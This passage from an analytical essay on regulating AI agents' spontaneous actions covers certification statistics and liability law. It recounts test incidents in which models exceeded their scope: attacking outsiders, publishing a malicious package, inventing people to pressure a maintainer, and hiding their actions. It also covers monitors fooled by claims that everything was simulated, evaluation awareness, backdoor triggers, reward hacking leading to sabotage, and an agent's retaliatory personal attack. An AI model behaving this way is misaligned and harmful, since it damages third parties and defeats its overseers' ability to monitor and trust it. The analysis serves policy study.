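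Anthropic still says that the models did nothing except try to solve the exercise, and that none worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But these findings cover only the four incidents in Anthropic's own tests. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 tried to hide what it had done, and its agents shared accounts.

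Anthropic's change of explanation between July and September does not affect the grade of instruction, because the prompts stayed the same. It matters more under the law of human agents, in which authority depends on what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. In July, Anthropic came close to saying that the models had such a reasonable belief, and in September it suggested that at least Mythos 5 did not. A rule based on deception or intent would have the same problem, because Anthropic's view of its model's reasoning changed within six weeks. A rule based only on whether anybody had authorised the target would have given the same result both times.

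### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic missed the January incident in its first review, which used AI agents to search about 141,000 runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR.

It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

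This is good evidence that such serious incidents had been rare at Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence of how often a model would do the same thing if it had the chance, because the first scan found no sign of internet access in about 98 per cent of the transcripts. Using Claude as the reviewer also carries some risk. Anthropic found that one of its existing monitors, also built on Claude, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated. The wider search did find that incident again.

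Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January intrusion. By the end of July, it had reached two of the three organisations affected by the other incidents, and neither had noticed anything. A legal duty that begins when a model acts without being asked would have done little to help them until someone read the logs.

### OpenAI and Meta

The hacking exercises that led to the Hugging Face breach were very difficult, and OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents also compromised some of the company's own systems. It calls such conduct "dangerous actions that no human directed", and adds that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting access and information that might help the group.

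Meta disclosed a similar case soon afterwards. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that people were treating quite different failures as the same. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their models to the internet by accident, and UK AISI did so on purpose. Martin said the failure they shared was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

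### Ordered attacks, unauthorised targets

The incidents are more alike in what the agents were told to do. In every case in the table, evaluators had told the agent to solve a hacking exercise and had removed or reduced the usual safeguards, but nobody had told it to attack the people or organisations it attacked.

| Incident | Stated limits | What nobody asked for | Outcome | Grade of instruction |
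|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 | No ban on approaching or deceiving outsiders | Attack on an open-source project, using invented people | Maintainer refused the code; no harm found | Ordered goal |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | Two actions beyond the test's scope | No harm found | Ordered goal |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | "No internet access"; no list of permitted targets | Intrusion into a third party's machine | Model read one person's information | Ordered goal |
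| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Same | Attack on a real company with a similar name | Model downloaded user records and deleted an account | Ordered goal |
| Anthropic, research model | Same | Intrusion into an unrelated company | Model stopped after recognising a real company | Ordered goal |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Same | Publication of a malicious package | Fifteen outside systems installed it; model entered one company's database | Ordered goal |
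| OpenAI, several models | Technical controls to keep agents off the internet | Intrusions at OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents obtained limited private data | Ordered goal at first, but despite a technical barrier |

Every incident in the table is spontaneous if a law treats an act as instructed only when someone ordered that specific act. If the law also counts acts that serve an ordered goal as instructed, almost none of the incidents are spontaneous, and a rule limited to spontaneous action would miss most of the year's best-known examples of AI agents behaving badly. The exceptions would be whatever OpenAI's agents did after giving up on their own exercises.

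Under Yao's test for AI agents, which is whether a chain of subgoals connects a human's objective to the harmful step, most of these acts were unauthorised means to an authorised end, because the agents were still trying to get the flag. Gemini's search for its own weights, reported in *Propensity Inference*, was further from the assigned job than any act in the UK AISI or Anthropic tests.

Many of the agents were also stuck. The research model's target had shut down, and the early Opus 4.6 had broken its own target. Opus 4.7 had spent most of its run failing to find the flag, and some of UK AISI's agents wrongly believed that the challenge had no permitted solution. A human security tester who was stuck would normally call the client. The nearest option available to Opus 4.6 was to stop, which it tried to do eight times, but the software did not let it.

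Commentators disagreed about how much to blame the models. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind the incidents, and she worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. The programmer Simon Willison found UK AISI's result "entirely unsurprising", given that the institute had enabled internet access and turned off the filters.

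Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, put more of the blame on the models. He pointed out that agents had repeatedly chosen methods their operators had not authorised when they looked useful. Several developers' models had done this, even though the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it.

UK AISI's own figures support Hobbhahn. All seven models had internet access and no cyber classifiers, but five of them never went beyond the test's scope in 44 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run out of 35. The less capable models may have lacked the skill, and the institute does not claim that misconfigured prompts affected every model equally. Still, if the set-up alone explained the result, Mythos 5 should not have stood out so much. When the institute asked for a hack of its own practice network, the agent invented people to put pressure on a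 volunteer who had nothing to do with it. Mitchell's summary also leaves this out, although it is the part that most needs explaining.

### A dispute that began with ordinary code

Another case resembles the attack on the open-source project, but it happened outside testing and did not begin with a hacking exercise. Anthropic describes an agent known as MJ Rathbun, which ran on the OpenClaw agent software and submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to try to force him to reverse the decision.

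Both agents tried to pressure a maintainer into accepting their code, but Mythos 5's code was malicious and part of an attack that evaluators had, in a broad sense, ordered. MJ Rathbun's grade depends on what its operator had told it. If the operator had told it to get its changes accepted, the personal attack was a means to an ordered goal, much like the invented people on GitHub. If the operator had told it to stand up for itself, it was acting under a general licence. If the operator had asked only for code, no instruction covered the personal attack, which would then be a much clearer example of spontaneous action than anything in the table.

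## Whether a low rate of spontaneous action can be certified

The attack on the matplotlib maintainer is a single case. Nobody knows how many other agents have had their code rejected and not retaliated, and a rule about spontaneous action would often depend on that number. Before a developer could sell an agent as a mere tool, somebody would have to certify that it rarely does things nobody asked for.

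Certification is a formal finding, before or during use, that a system meets a stated limit. Here the certificate would have to read something like this:

> In configuration C, across circumstances D, the system takes spontaneous actions of severity S in less than a fraction p of its runs, with 95 per cent confidence.

For the accounts assistant, C would specify the exact model, system prompt, tools and approval steps. D might be month-ends at manufacturing companies, including months with missing invoices or signs of fraud. S could be sending company records to an outsider, and p could be one month-end in 10,000. The confidence level means that an agent whose true rate was p or higher would pass the test no more than one time in twenty.

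### Three million clean runs

Suppose evaluators run an agent $n$ times and it never misbehaves. If the true chance of misbehaviour is $p$ in every run, and no run influences another, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The evaluators want to know how high $p$ could be before their clean record would look like a fluke. The usual convention draws the line at a 5 per cent chance, so they solve

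$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, if an agent completes 300 test runs without misbehaving, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, agents carrying out a million tasks a day would misbehave 10,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million runs without misbehaviour.

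Long tasks make this very expensive. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took roughly ten hours or more, and at ten hours each, the 3 million clean runs needed to support a one-in-a-million claim would take about 3,400 years of agent time. Even *Propensity Inference* averaged only about 27,000 runs per model, which would support a claim of about one in 9,000 if every run were clean. A single bad run raises the upper limit to about $4.7/n$, so the one-in-a-million claim would then need 4.7 million runs.

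UK AISI's hacking test in July was far smaller. Mythos 5 had 9 bad runs out of 43, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 out of 35. Wilson's method, a standard way to put a range on a small sample, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 35 per cent for Mythos 5 and about 0.5 to 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other five models had no bad runs, but they averaged fewer than nine runs each. Nine clean runs rule out only rates above about 28 per cent, so no single model's record shows that it is safer than Mythos 5 appeared to be. Together, the five records are stronger evidence of a difference. If the runs were independent and all six models were equally prone to misbehave, the chance that all nine bad runs would come from Mythos 5 would be about one in 900.

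### Runs that influence each other

The runs were not independent, however, because some Mythos 5 agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had created. Some of those later agents might not have misbehaved if the first had left no accounts behind. The nine bad runs therefore provide less information than nine independent ones would, and the true range is wider than 11 to 35 per cent.

Evaluators could prevent this by wiping the environment between runs. But customers' agents will share one internet, where an agent can leave accounts and messages for others to find, so a test that wipes everything would not measure how misconduct spreads.

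Repeating a scenario causes a less obvious kind of dependence. If a model behaves well in a scenario once, it will probably do so again, so the second run adds less than a new scenario would. For $m$ repeats of each scenario, with a correlation of $\rho$ between repeats, the effective number of runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In UK AISI's October 2026 investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 through 100 scenarios three times each and recorded no attacks. The upper limit on its attack rate is 1 per cent if the 300 runs were independent, but 3 per cent if repeats of a scenario always gave the same result, because only 100 runs would then count. GPT-5.5 also made no attacks in five repeats of the same scenarios, which puts its upper limit between 0.6 and 3 per cent.

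The same problem can arise within one long run. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which its research model had stood down, the model stood down again within ten actions 5.5 per cent of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of standing down, the model would have about a 90 per cent chance of doing so within 400 actions. But if a model that carries on once tends to carry on again, it might never stand down. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

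### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Evaluators may be able to estimate the chance of a rare act before it happens. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if that behaviour never appears in the test. A model assigns a probability to every piece of text it could write, so evaluators can calculate very small chances of a specific harmful answer without sampling millions of replies.

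Most prompts have a negligible chance of producing the behaviour. The risk in deployment comes largely from the worst few, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability, $p_{\max}$, rises with the number of prompts $n$ in a regular way:

$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx A\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate $A$ and $k$ from the riskiest prompts in a small test and then extend the line. Suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and $k$ is 0.1. The formula then predicts a chance of about one in 1,000 for the worst of a million prompts, a serious risk that the original test would almost certainly have missed. The forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the tests contained, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions.

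Forecasting is the best solution so far to the problem of 3 million runs, but it works better for short answers than for long agent runs. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in the run that put a malicious package on PyPI. No single piece of text amounts to that attack, so evaluators cannot calculate its probability directly. The forecast also assumes that the test prompts come from the same mixture as real use. It can predict a worse example of a situation in the sample, but not a situation that the sample leaves out.

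### Circumstances nobody thought to test

The 2026 incidents arose in such a situation. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not indicate misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one to its pre-release tests, but expects that other gaps remain.

A certificate issued before those incidents could have been accurate about everything the audits covered and still been useless to the companies that the models attacked. Repeating the same audits would only have given a more precise estimate of the rate of spontaneous action in the circumstances they tested, which were not the circumstances of the attacks.

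Suppose that one real task in 1,000 leaves an agent with no permitted way to finish, and that the agent attacks an outsider in 60 per cent of those cases. Over a million tasks, that is about 600 attacks. A random sample of 300 tasks has about a 74 per cent chance of including none in which the agent gets stuck. Evaluators who construct the situation deliberately will find the fault within a few runs, but the 60 per cent they measure is not the rate in ordinary use. To calculate that rate, they also need to know how often agents get stuck in real tasks.

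Mythos 5's July rate of 21 per cent is an average over an unplanned mix of sound and misconfigured prompts. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the misconfigured prompts put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 received these prompts in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of them. This count is separate from the nine runs in which it took unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

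Anthropic's resampling experiments show how much a model's rate of attacks can depend on the details of a scenario. Researchers stop a transcript at a chosen step, edit what the model has just read, and let it continue from there many times. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 attack much less often, but had less effect on Mythos 5.

| Change to the Mythos 5 transcript | What the model did |
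|---|---|
| Signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | Acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but acted about as often as before |
| A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays |
| A reminder to touch only named targets, as the latest message | Stopped at once in 90% of replays |
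| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |
| No reminder | Never stopped |

In this situation, a one-line scope reminder at the start of the job lost more than half its effect on Mythos 5 in three turns, and the run had hundreds of turns left. Operators might reasonably assume that one reminder would last, so a certificate that listed a scope reminder under C would have to specify how often the software repeats it.

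Permission to quit also made a large difference. When researchers told the research model that it could abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. Without that option, the model had attacked a stranger's systems. This result is useful to agent designers, but it is also another reason to certify the whole configuration.

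These percentages are somewhat biased because the replays start partway through a run, so the model may be continuing earlier misconduct, and because AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between edited versions than in any absolute rate. This is a problem for certification, because p is an absolute rate.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran similar experiments with the attack on the open-source project. They edited the compaction summary, the notes from which a model continues when its transcript grows too long. Their edits pointed out in up to sixteen ways that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With all sixteen, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25. The 95 per cent interval for that attack rate is about 4 to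 30 per cent, so nobody could certify the instruction as a reliable safeguard.

Asking models about their intentions cannot replace observing what they do. In one comparison of seven models, six often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The gap between the models' answers and their actions was much smaller when researchers asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether the attack would harm a real person.

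### New versions and retrained models

Developers replace models every few months, and each replacement is a new configuration. Anthropic later built simulations of the incidents. In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30 per cent.

A certificate for Mythos 5 would have been little evidence about its successor, and the next change may be in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that propensities might change suddenly with scale. Its main claims about misalignment use terms such as "very unlikely" and "low", and it supports one of them partly with experience of earlier models. That is a reasonable argument for a company to make, but such experience is weaker evidence than a new test.

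Customers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none.

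In a further experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. The request, which separates instructed from spontaneous action, therefore affected what the model learned. In another experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and its wider misbehaviour also appeared only with that phrase. An evaluator who did not know the phrase could run the model any number of times without seeing the misbehaviour.

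Developers can cause the same problem by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on coding tasks it could pass that way. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When given work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

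Standard safety training with chat-style prompts then made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the misconduct persisted in agent tasks. A certifier who relied on conversations would have passed the model. Some of these changes are easy to prevent. For example, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable stopped most of the wider misbehaviour. But a certifier would need to know a lot about how the developer trained the model, and a certificate should lapse when anyone trains it further.

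### UK AISI's October tests

The October investigation came closer than most research to the kind of test a certificate would need. Järviniemi and colleagues automatically generated 100 varied scenarios, each a simulated hacking exercise with a stated target. Every run began with notes on earlier failed attempts. The researchers then counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, such as the maintainer of an open-source project.

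| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
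| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

All these attacks served an ordered goal, so a certifier would first have to decide whether they count as spontaneous.

The last two rows look alike for different reasons. Opus 5.5 never developed and tested an attack on an outsider, and its reasoning mostly cited scope or harm. GPT-5.5 sometimes did, and usually stopped because it met or expected an obstacle, such as the difficulty of creating an account. A more capable model with the same inclinations might get past the obstacle. Järviniemi and colleagues think practical barriers might partly explain why rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. A certificate that reported only the zero would not distinguish a model that could not finish the attack from one that declined to start it.

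Opus 4.8's rate of 8 per cent might have been higher if its runs had lasted longer. In 153 of 200 runs, its long reasoning used up its text limit before the scheduled end, whereas in much ordinary use the software would have let it continue from a summary. The team also used Opus 5, one of the models under test, to play the simulated world and classify the results. That is convenient for research, but a certifier would want a grader that was not among the models being tested.

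UK AISI's results are hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time in Anthropic's replication, but delivered malicious code in 1 per cent or less of UK AISI's runs. A regulator that set p at 5 per cent would have certified both models on UK AISI's tests but refused them on Anthropic's. Although the two organisations did not count exactly the same acts, and Anthropic's exercise had no solution within its stated scope, both were trying to measure whether models attack outsiders during a hacking exercise.

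Even UK AISI's results depend on where the model starts. Opus 5 seldom delivered an attack in the 100 scenarios, but it often continued the original attack when restarted partway through it. UK AISI's earlier sabotage tests showed the same gap between starting and continuing. A certificate for agents that take over unfinished work therefore needs to cover that situation.

### Models that recognise a test

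Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can hide a tendency towards misconduct, because the model may behave well only because it suspects that evaluators are watching. Recognising a simulation can have the opposite effect, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may attack more freely than it would in the real world.

Both problems affected the October results. Järviniemi and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 per cent attack rate might overstate how often it would attack real people. The newer Anthropic models often suspected an alignment test, so their low rates might understate how often they would attack when they suspected nothing.

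Only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs included reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, its answer identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. The question itself may have prompted that answer, but the gap suggests that a search of the model's reasoning could miss many cases in which it suspects a test.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested reduces the number of useful runs. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 300 runs but suspects a test in 240 of them. Only the other 60 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5 per cent for such runs instead of 1 per cent. If the model always suspects a test, the upper limit is 100 per cent, however many runs the evaluators add.

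UK AISI and Anthropic explain the improvement in newer models differently. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment, because evaluation awareness rose substantially at the same time. Anthropic gives more credit to training. In its September assessment, it reported that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models and was lowest in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning in a test kept separate from training. Anthropic considers this some evidence for its explanation, but says it never found a single root cause of the original problem.

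Both accounts could be true, since training could have made the models both better behaved and quicker to recognize a test. Anthropic's result on the separate test is useful because it points to a cause that researchers can switch on and off, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in attacks came from that cause. UK AISI's caution is the safer basis for a certificate, because a certifier has to show that the model is safe when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

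Evaluation awareness is also rising. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and an AI judge looked for transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

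cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. That is the figure a certifier needs most. A model that recognised every test but behaved the same way regardless would be perfectly certifiable. The natural experiment is to run the same scenarios with the model's suspicion raised in some and lowered in others, and compare the rates of misconduct.

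Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to discard runs in which the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5 produced similar output in the July incident while it was attacking a real person, and OpenAI has reported such statements in 0.76 per cent of internal traffic from real work. A developer that discarded these runs could remove the same failures that led to the incidents.

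### What propensity measurements can support

Despite all this, the measurements are fairly consistent. Mythos 5 had the worst record in UK AISI's July test and October scenarios and in Anthropic's replication, and Anthropic also describes it as an outlier in separate tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. Its rate of unsanctioned action in July was about seven times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its rate of attempted attacks in the simulated October scenarios was about nine times Sol's. The similarity of these ratios is partly luck, because GPT-5.6 Sol had only one bad run in July. But if each test's results applied only to that test, the same model would be unlikely to do worst so often.

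Changing a configuration also has predictable effects. Recent reminders work better than old ones, a permitted exit reduces attacks, and instructions to act independently increase unsanctioned action. A certifier could therefore give a separate rate for each condition instead of a single rate for the model.

Finding a bad model also takes far fewer runs than clearing a good one. If an agent misbehaves in 60 per cent of runs, it has about a one in 10,000 chance of getting through ten independent runs without misbehaving. A regulator with a modest budget could therefore refuse a certificate to a model like Mythos 5 within a day, although it could not prove that any model's rate was below one in a million. It could also require a new version to do no worse than the last on the same scenarios. Anthropic's researchers would trust that comparison more than an absolute rate.

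The tests may agree because they repeatedly expose the same weakness, since UK AISI modelled its scenarios on the July incident and Anthropic modelled its replication on its own incident. Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim about tasks other than hacking. Anthropic has also cautioned that different rates in another set of audits might partly reflect a failure to find the version of a scenario most likely to make a particular model fail. A model that does well may therefore have a weakness that nobody has found.

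Medicines regulators face much the same statistical limit. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none suffers a particular side effect, the trial still cannot rule out a rate of one in 1,000. Regulators approve drugs on such evidence and collect reports from patients afterwards. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because an AI system, unlike a drug, may act differently when it is being tested.

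Certification during use would follow the same approach but avoid some problems with simulations, because the circumstances are real and there are far more runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that evaluation before release is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. According to the institute, the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only in monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review. The institute recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and reauthorising them at intervals.

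The accuracy of a rate measured in use depends on how many incidents the monitor catches. If it catches a share $q$ of them, a record with no detected incidents gives an upper limit of about $3/(qn)$, so missing half doubles the limit. Estimating $q$ is difficult because monitors may miss the most serious incidents for the same reason. For example, Mythos 5's reasoning would have fooled monitoring that caught Anthropic's other main incidents when the company tested it.

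## Responsibility and misuse: arguments for and against the criterion

An attack that an AI agent starts by itself can do the same damage as one that a criminal orders. Better monitors and longer tests would measure the rate of spontaneous action more accurately, but they would not show why the law should treat the two kinds of attack differently. The case for a separate rule for spontaneous action depends on whom the law can punish, what users can guard against, and how many well-behaved models a broader rule would cover. The case against it is that a rule limited to spontaneous action would miss the attacks that criminals order.

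### When nobody gave the order

The responsibility argument runs as follows:

1. If a person orders a harmful act, the law can deter and punish that person.
2. If nobody ordered the act, there may be nobody to deter or punish.
3. The law needs extra rules where it has nobody to deter or punish.
4. It therefore needs extra rules for spontaneous action.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes the kind of case that makes the second premise plausible. A user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it. The agent cannot be guilty, because the law does not recognize software as having a mind. The user never intended the crime, and the developer could not have predicted it. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by machines whose behavior their makers cannot foresee.

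Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have held legal status through human officeholders. Courts could find, question, prosecute and replace those people. AI agents act without legal status, sometimes with no identifiable human to answer for them.

One argument against the criterion is that the law often holds people responsible for things they never ordered. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should judge AI programs by objective standards instead of looking for a guilty mind. Where a law requires intent, courts would presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people who designed, maintained or used the program would have to exercise reasonable care,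 and in general, using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. Ayres and Balkin add that courts consider what defendants were thinking mainly to protect human liberty, for example so that people do not censor themselves for fear of a lawsuit, and that software has no such liberty to protect.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also want courts to be able to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. They propose factors for deciding when to do so, and they would not make the AI a legal person.

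Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. A developer that holds the safety test results and can change the model is an obvious candidate for liability, even if it did not order the act. Kolt also quotes a warning that agency law, applied naively, would reward operators for failing to control their programs, because principals are less likely to be liable for agents who act more independently. A rule that excused people whenever an act was spontaneous would create the same incentive, and California's AB 316 already bars that defence.

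These proposals narrow the gap but don't close it. Liability for negligence normally covers only foreseeable harm. We can foresee that some agents will misbehave in some way, but Yao objects that this establishes only that somebody owed a duty of care, not how to divide the fault between the user and the developer. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that scholars who apply agency law to AI rely heavily on the common law and leave out other systems, such as civil law, so their answers may not suit every country.

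*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that liability for humans will often be insufficient as agents run for longer with less monitoring, so the law should also sanction the agents themselves, for example by confiscating their funds. Courts would then need to tell one AI from another. Such sanctions would be hard to apply to the accounts assistant, which has thousands of identical copies and no money.

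The responsibility argument therefore holds in a weaker form. When an AI acts spontaneously, there is usually still somebody to sue, but it is much harder to convict anyone of a crime that requires intent, and harder to decide who should pay. This is a good reason to give developers duties in advance, but it doesn't justify exempting ordered acts from those duties.

### Whether an ordered goal covers every means

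The size of the gap depends partly on whether a person who sets a goal is responsible for the means an agent chooses. Yao illustrates unauthorised means with the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

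Heyneman had clearly authorised the agent to approach people connected with the event. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan that Heyneman and the agent shared, or a method the agent chose without proposing it to him.

Kolt discusses a much looser instruction, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The agent has to choose the platform, the customers and the marketing. If it sold counterfeit handbags, its user could truthfully say that nobody had asked for counterfeits. But anyone who sees a tenfold return in a few months should ask how it was made.

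*Operational Agency* (2026) describes a user who asks only for a comprehensive report on market trends. The AI creates other agents that collect vast amounts of copyrighted material. Nothing in the request indicates that this will happen, and a user with no experience of such systems might have no reason to expect it.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario at the other extreme, in which criminals tell an agent to extort cryptocurrency. The agent finds a 16-year-old boy who has boasted online about his profits, makes fake pornographic images of him and threatens to send them to his family and classmates. The criminals chose neither the boy nor the method, but their responsibility is hardly in doubt, because the goal they set was itself a crime.

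Someone who orders an agent to pursue a lawful goal is not responsible for every means it uses, but saying nothing about the means does not fully excuse them either. Their responsibility should depend in large part on what a reasonable person would have expected the agent to do, and that changes as incidents become public. Krook would make users strictly liable for "common knowledge risks". Under such a rule, someone who let an agent negotiate contracts overnight before the Davos story might have an excuse that a later user would not.

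In Yao's account of the personal attack on the matplotlib maintainer, the operator reportedly let the agent find bugs, submit code, respond to activity on GitHub and write a blog with minimal prompts, and did not review the attack before the agent published it. This sounds more like general permission to act than an order to retaliate. But letting an agent publish without review is an obvious risk that a court could reasonably call negligent, so there is a person to hold responsible for the attack even though nobody asked for it.

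If legal responsibility depended only on whether somebody had ordered the act, the law would also encourage vague orders. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an agent might hide its lawbreaking even from the person it serves, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. For example, a finance director might tell the accounts assistant to make the auditors' questions go away and avoid asking how.

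### Faults that careful users cannot avoid

The warning argument is about prevention instead of punishment:

1. Users can avoid ordered harm by not ordering it.
2. They cannot avoid spontaneous harm by taking care, because they do not know it is coming.
3. Regulators most need to hear about faults that users cannot avoid.
4. Developers should therefore report spontaneous acts, even harmless ones.

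Kolt's discussion of what users know supports the second premise. People who deploy an agent have limited information about its abilities and weaknesses, particularly in a new setting, and may struggle even afterwards to tell whether it did the job effectively and ethically. A developer is much better placed to notice a pattern. For example, a company whose accounts assistant emails a regulator may know of only that one incident, while the developer may learn that the same thing happened at forty companies and investigate it as a fault.

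Users have some control, since instructions to consult humans and recent reminders about scope both reduce unsanctioned action in tests. But users can only write a prompt that guards against a fault if they already know about it, so this objection supports the case for reports.

The first premise is weaker because it considers only the user. If the agent belongs to a criminal, a hospital cannot avoid an attack by prompting more carefully, so an ordered attack is as hard for the hospital to avoid as a spontaneous one.

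Users can also order an act without realising it is harmful. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, tests them on everyday hazards such as allergies and drug interactions. A careful human assistant would recognise these hazards, but only by combining two facts that look harmless separately. Suppose a user asks an agent to order satay for a dinner party, and an old email mentions one guest's peanut allergy. An agent that places the order has done exactly what the user asked. A regulator would want to know if agents often missed such hazards, but a duty to report only spontaneous acts would not cover these cases.

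The warning argument therefore supports a reporting duty that includes spontaneous acts but extends beyond them. The argument is stronger for reports than for bans, because a report takes little effort and a developer can file one before anyone knows how often the fault occurs.

### Capable models that stay within their instructions

Supporters of the criterion can also argue that a rule based on capability alone would cover too much:

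1. Every strong general model could do serious harm if somebody instructed it to and removed its safeguards.
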